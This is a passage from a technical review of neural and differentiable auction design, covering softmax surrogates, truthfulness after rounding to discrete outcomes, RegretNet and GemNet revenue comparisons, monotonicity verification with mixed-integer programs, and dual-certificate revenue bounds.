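Gradients that use the known structure of the auction usually did better than sampling, especially with many prices or items. The main exception is the dynamic AMAs, which also provide the most closely matched comparison of the two methods. None of these studies includes a straight-through gradient. *Joint-perturbation simultaneous pseudo-gradient* (2024) covers many kinds of auction, but it compares a new zeroth-order estimator with the classical one.

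Outside auctions, *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) reports that zeroth-order gradients can beat straight-through ones when there is enough computation for many perturbations. With fewer perturbations, the variance of the zeroth-order gradients slows training. Either method could work better in an auction, since running the exact rule takes little computation for a short menu and a lot for millions of allocations.

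No study here compares a softmax, a straight-through gradient and random perturbations by training the same static AMA with each, from the same starting point and with the same computing time. Two bidders and two items would be enough for a first test. In that setting, Duan and colleagues' VVCA, trained with random perturbations, earned slightly less than separate Myerson auctions. Training the same weights and boosts with a softmax would show whether the perturbations caused the shortfall.

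## Whether truthfulness and feasibility survive the return to discrete outcomes

Comparing auctions by revenue is fair only if they are truthful and the seller can carry out their allocations. Researchers may establish these properties for the smooth rule used in training or the exact rule used at sale, but a guarantee for one may not hold for the other.

### Gaming a softmax

Suppose the posted-price seller keeps the softmax at sale. A buyer who bids b gets the item with probability σ(κ(b − p)) and pays p on getting it. If the buyer's value is v, expected utility is

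(v − p)·σ(κ(b − p)).

The bid changes only the chance of a sale. A buyer with a value above the price wants a certain sale and should bid as high as possible, while a buyer with a value below the price should bid zero. Either way, if the price isn't close to 0 or 1, misreporting gains the buyer about

|v − p| / (1 + exp(κ|v − p|)).

This gain is largest, at 0.28/κ, for values about 1.28/κ away from the price. Averaged over uniformly distributed values, it is about 1.6/κ². With κ = 10, the largest gain is 0.028 and the average is 0.016. With κ = 1,000, they are 0.0003 and 0.000002.

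Honest buyers can also lose by taking part. With κ = 10 and a price of 0.50, a buyer with value 0.40 gets the item 27 percent of the time and loses 0.10 each time.

The payment, rather than the allocation, prevents the softmax auction from being truthful. By Rochet's theorem, which Curry and colleagues restate in their survey, truthful payments exist exactly when the allocation is the slope of a convex utility function. The softmax allocation meets this condition because it is the slope of a smoothed maximum, (1/κ)·ln Σⱼ exp(κsⱼ), which is convex. With this function as the buyer's utility, the truthful payment is the softmax-weighted price minus H/κ, where H is the entropy of the choice, −Σⱼ wⱼ ln wⱼ for softmax weights wⱼ. This discount is largest for buyers who are nearly indifferent between options. With κ = 10, it costs the seller about 0.03 on average, so the truthful softmax auction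 earned 0.219 instead of 0.25.

The exact maximum needs no discount. With it, any menu is truthful and individually rational, however well or badly it was trained, and so is an AMA with any positive weights and any boosts. An inaccurate surrogate can therefore lower the revenue of these auctions but can't make them untruthful. Their allocations are also feasible, because the maximum is taken over a list of allocations that the seller can carry out.

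But the program must apply the maximum to the actual bids. Dütting and colleagues solved a linear program for an auction with five possible values per item, then rounded real bids to the nearest one. The linear program's constraints cover only those five values, so a bidder whose value is rounded up may pay more than the item is worth to them. With two bidders and three items, regret averaged 0.019 and losses from taking part averaged 0.027. The auction's revenue of 1.53, compared with 1.291 for RegretNet, is therefore inflated.

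### Rounding RegretNet's fractions

RegretNet's regret is measured on its fractional allocation rule. If the seller draws winners with the network's probabilities and keeps expected payments the same, the measurement still applies to bidders who care only about their average payoff, because their incentives don't change. Giving each item to its most likely winner creates a different auction, and nobody has measured its regret.

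An example with one buyer shows how much can change when outcomes become discrete again. Suppose a buyer who values the item at v and bids b gets it with probability b and pays b²/2 on average. The buyer's expected utility is vb − b²/2, which is highest at b = v, so regret is zero. In RegretNet, this corresponds to a payment network that charges half the buyer's reported value for the allocation.

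After rounding, the seller sells whenever the bid b is above 1/2 and still charges half the reported value of what the buyer receives, which is now b/2. A buyer with value 0.9 pays 0.45 by bidding truthfully but about 0.25 by bidding just over 0.5. A buyer with value 0.4 gets nothing by bidding truthfully but gains about 0.15 by bidding just over 0.5. Average regret rises from zero to 0.094.

The rounded allocation is still usable here because it matches that of a posted price of 1/2. If the seller discards the learned payments and charges every winner 1/2, the auction is truthful and revenue rises from 1/6 to 1/4. With several items, there may be no payments that make the rounded allocation truthful. If bidders want bundles, even the fractions may not match any lottery, as with the three overlapping pairs.

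### How much revenue a little regret can buy

For one additive buyer and two uniform items, RegretNet's revenue is 0.554, which is above the truthful optimum of 0.550 (more precisely, 0.5492). The standard error on 10,000 test profiles is about 0.004, so chance could explain much of the excess. The measured regret is under 0.001 but could explain all of it, because allowing a small regret can raise revenue by much more than the regret itself.

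For example, suppose a seller with a posted price of 1/2 also offers a coin toss to buyers who report values between 0.46 and 0.50, and charges winners their full bid. This adds 0.0096 to revenue, almost 4 percent. Buyers in that range would do better to report 0.46, as would some buyers just above 0.50, but average regret is 0.0008, one-twelfth of the added revenue.

Jiang and colleagues report a similar case with a known optimum. Two bidders each value two items at 3 or 7, with a 30 percent chance of the lower value. The best truthful auction earns 12.740. RegretNet earned 12.805 with a regret of 0.0095, so its excess revenue was about seven times its regret.

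A low average regret can also include cases where a bidder gains much more by misreporting. Dütting and colleagues note that an average regret of 0.001 only ensures that regret exceeds 0.01 in at most 10 percent of cases. They measure regret by searching from 1,000 random misreports with 2,000 gradient steps each, which gives a lower bound because a better search could find more profitable misreports.

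### Menus that must not conflict

AMAs exclude some truthful auctions, but a set of menus, one per bidder, can represent any truthful auction. Each menu depends only on the other bidders' bids, and each bidder gets their best option from it. *GemNet* learns such menus with neural networks. Bidders then have no reason to lie, but two of them may choose the same item. Scaling down their shares could give them a reason to lie again, because each bidder's bid affects the rivals' menus and choices, and therefore the scaling.

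Training maximizes softmax revenue minus a penalty for items whose softmax-weighted allocations add up to more than about 1. The researchers then pick the saved version with the highest revenue among those with a conflict rate of at most 0.1 or 0.5 percent, depending on the task. They remove the remaining conflicts by changing prices.

Suppose two bidders value an item at 0.70 and 0.68, and each bidder's menu offers it for 0.60, so both would buy. The program can raise the first bidder's price above 0.70 so that only the second buys. This higher price applies whenever the second bidder's value is 0.68, regardless of the first bidder's value, because a bidder's menu can't depend on that bidder's own bid.

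To find the price changes, the researchers put the values on a grid. For each grid point of the rivals' values, they solve a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables are yes-or-no decisions. The solution gives the smallest changes that make the bidder prefer a feasible option at every grid value. A solution always exists, since prices can be raised until the bidder buys nothing. With two bidders, adjusting one bidder's menus is enough.

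Real bids fall between grid points. The researchers limit how quickly the networks' outputs can change with the bids, which also limits how much utilities can change between grid points. The program requires the best option to lead by more than this change. When the auction runs, each menu uses the price changes from the grid point nearest to the rivals' bids, so bidders can't influence the changes to their own prices. According to the paper's theorems, the resulting auction is truthful and feasible for every valuation profile.

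However, the stated margin is larger than one grid step, and no useful menu can satisfy it everywhere. For example, on a grid of hundredths, a bidder who faces a price near 0.50 is almost indifferent at some grid value. Where the original choices caused no conflict, the faster version of the program mostly drops the margin and only requires those choices to remain the best. Switching options near such a point does no harm if the rivals' choices leave room, but the main proof assumes that no bidder switches. A seller who needs the guarantee should therefore check these points separately.

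The computation is practical only with shortcuts. For two bidders and two items, a grid of 100 values per item requires 10,000 programs. At an average of 2.7 hours each, they would take about three years run one after another. Skipping grid points without conflicts leaves 3,527 programs. Keeping most of the original choices, ignoring options that nobody wants and using a coarser grid where possible reduce the average time to about one second per program, or roughly an hour in total. The number of programs still grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items, although the researchers tested auctions with up to eight bidders and ten items.

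| Setting, additive values uniform on [0,1] | Separate Myerson auctions | AMenuNet | GemNet | RegretNet-type (approximately truthful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 2 bidders, 5 items | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.310 | 2.437 |
| 3 bidders, 3 items | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 |
| 3 bidders, 5 items | 2.657 | 2.801 | 3.124 | 2.651 |

GemNet earned more than the other truthful auctions in every row. In the last row, the RegretNet-type network earned slightly less than separate auctions, so its training probably went wrong. These figures don't isolate the revenue lost to the price adjustment. In a test with three bidders and two items, one shortcut, which allows only price increases, lowered revenue only slightly, from 5.027 to 5.021.

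### Verifying a rule for one item

For a single item, payments can make a deterministic allocation rule truthful exactly when the rule is monotone, meaning that a winner who raises their bid still wins. The winner then pays the lowest bid that would have won. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* uses this fact to check a network trained through a softmax.

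The network has two hidden layers of 20 nodes, each of which outputs either zero or a linear function of its inputs, so one yes-or-no variable per node is enough to describe the network exactly. For every bidder i and every other possible winner j (including the seller), a mixed-integer program checks whether there is a bid at which i wins and a higher bid at which j wins instead. If no such pair exists in any of the n² programs, the exact rule is monotone for all bids, not just those on a grid.

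If the check fails, the researchers can retrain the network from a new random start or penalize the violations the programs found. The penalty uses the softmax shares, because the exact choice has no gradient, but the next check covers the exact rule. As a last resort, they correct the price at each sale. If a bidder would win with bids from 0.4 to 0.5, lose from 0.5 to 0.6 and win again above 0.6, the corrected price is 0.6. This makes the auction truthful whatever the network has learned, but a bid of 0.45 no longer wins, and the item stays unsold.

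A further step raises each bidder's price to the most profitable level at or above the lowest winning bid, given the rivals' bids. For one buyer with uniform values, this raises a learned threshold from 0.37 to 0.50. The auction stays truthful because the new price doesn't depend on the bidder's own bid, and it stays feasible because raising a price never creates a second winner.

The benchmark is the revenue from always selling to the bidder with the highest marginal profit. This rule is usually not monotone, so its revenue is an upper limit that truthful deterministic auctions may not reach. The learned auctions fell short of this limit by an average of 0.26 percent with two bidders, 0.36 percent with three and 0.87 percent with five. For randomly generated distributions with three to five bidders, at least 60 percent of training runs passed the check without repair.

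Two distributions designed to be difficult did need repairs. For one of them, the highest revenue among runs that passed without repairs was 0.452. Penalties and corrected prices raised this to 0.463, close to the upper limit of 0.468. Some of these runs took up to six hours to train and evaluate, mostly because the price correction requires solving extra programs for each of 10,000 test profiles.

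The same check can make RegretNet exactly truthful for one item. The researchers trained it through a softmax, then switched to the exact winner, discarded the payment network and charged the winner the lowest bid that would still have won, with the same price increases as before. Its average shortfall was 2.7 percent with two bidders, 3.6 percent with three and 2.8 percent with five. With five bidders, a second-price auction with a well-chosen minimum price fell short by only 2.4 percent. RegretNet had little tuning and didn't use the known distribution of values, so these results don't measure the cost of truthfulness precisely. Its larger networks, with 50 nodes per layer, took 21 to 100 minutes to verify with five bidders.

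When bidders have separate values for several items, truthfulness requires the allocation to be the gradient of a convex utility function, not just monotone. The single-item program doesn't check this condition.

### How much revenue is left to gain

An exactly truthful auction may still earn less than the best truthful one. Jiang and colleagues bound this shortfall with dual certificates, which are upper limits on the revenue a truthful auction can earn. They relax the revenue-maximization problem by replacing each truthfulness constraint with a term that rewards the seller for satisfying it and penalizes violations.

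For a single buyer, let λ(v, v′) be the size of the penalty if a buyer with value v would gain by reporting v′. Raising the payment at v by one unit adds the probability f(v) to revenue and makes v less attractive as a misreport, but it also makes lying more attractive to buyers with value v. Unless these effects cancel out, the seller in the relaxed problem could collect an unlimited amount. The penalties must therefore balance like a flow, so that the total leaving v equals f(v) plus the total arriving from other values. The payments then drop out, and the relaxed problem sells whenever the virtual value

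Φ(v) = v − (1/f(v))·Σ λ(v′, v)(v′ − v)

is positive.

In the posted-price example, the simplest balanced choice sends all the flow from each value to "not taking part". Then Φ(v) = v, and the upper bound on revenue is the buyer's average value, 1/2. A better choice sends the flow from each value to the next lower one. As the grid gets finer, Φ(v) then approaches Myerson's 2v − 1, whose positive part averages 1/4. This bound equals the revenue at the best price, which proves that no truthful auction earns more.

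With several bidders and items, a neural network outputs the probabilities of flow moving between values. Solving a system of linear equations then turns these probabilities into balanced flows, so even a badly trained network gives a valid bound, though it may be loose.

The grid rounds values up, which overstates revenue. For uniform values, a correction subtracts the rounding from each virtual value and gives a valid limit for the original continuous values. For two bidders and two items, the limits are:

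| Grid values per item | Limit on the grid | Limit for continuous values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.563 | 1.186 |
| 10 | 1.023 | 0.944 |
| 25 | 0.943 | 0.912 |
| 50 | 0.908 | 0.892 |

An ordinary linear program was too large to solve with 12 or more values per item.

In these tests GemNet earned 0.876, so the best truthful auction can earn at most 0.016 more. The true gap may be much smaller. For one buyer and two items, the limit with 50 grid values was 0.558, about 1.6 percent above the known optimum, and a grid of 200 values lowered it to 0.552. If the error is similar with two bidders, GemNet's auction is already close to optimal. The GemNet paper gives this auction's revenue as 0.878 in a table but 0.8979 in the text. The second figure is above the limit, so it can't be the average revenue of a truthful auction.

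RegretNet's revenue of 0.908 also exceeds the limit, although its measured regret is only 0.001. With three bidders, GemNet's revenue of 1.079 and RegretNet's of 1.111 are both below the limit of 1.120, so the comparison can't show whether violations of truthfulness inflated RegretNet's revenue. Computing the largest of these limits took 5 to 10 hours on up to four graphics processors.

For distributions other than the uniform, Jiang and colleagues prove a valid upper limit on revenue, but it is loose on coarse grids. In their tests with values from a beta distribution, they report only the limit for the grid version of the problem. For two bidders and two items, that limit was 0.588 and GemNet's revenue was 0.558. The 5 percent gap is therefore not a proven bound on GemNet's distance from the optimum for continuous values.
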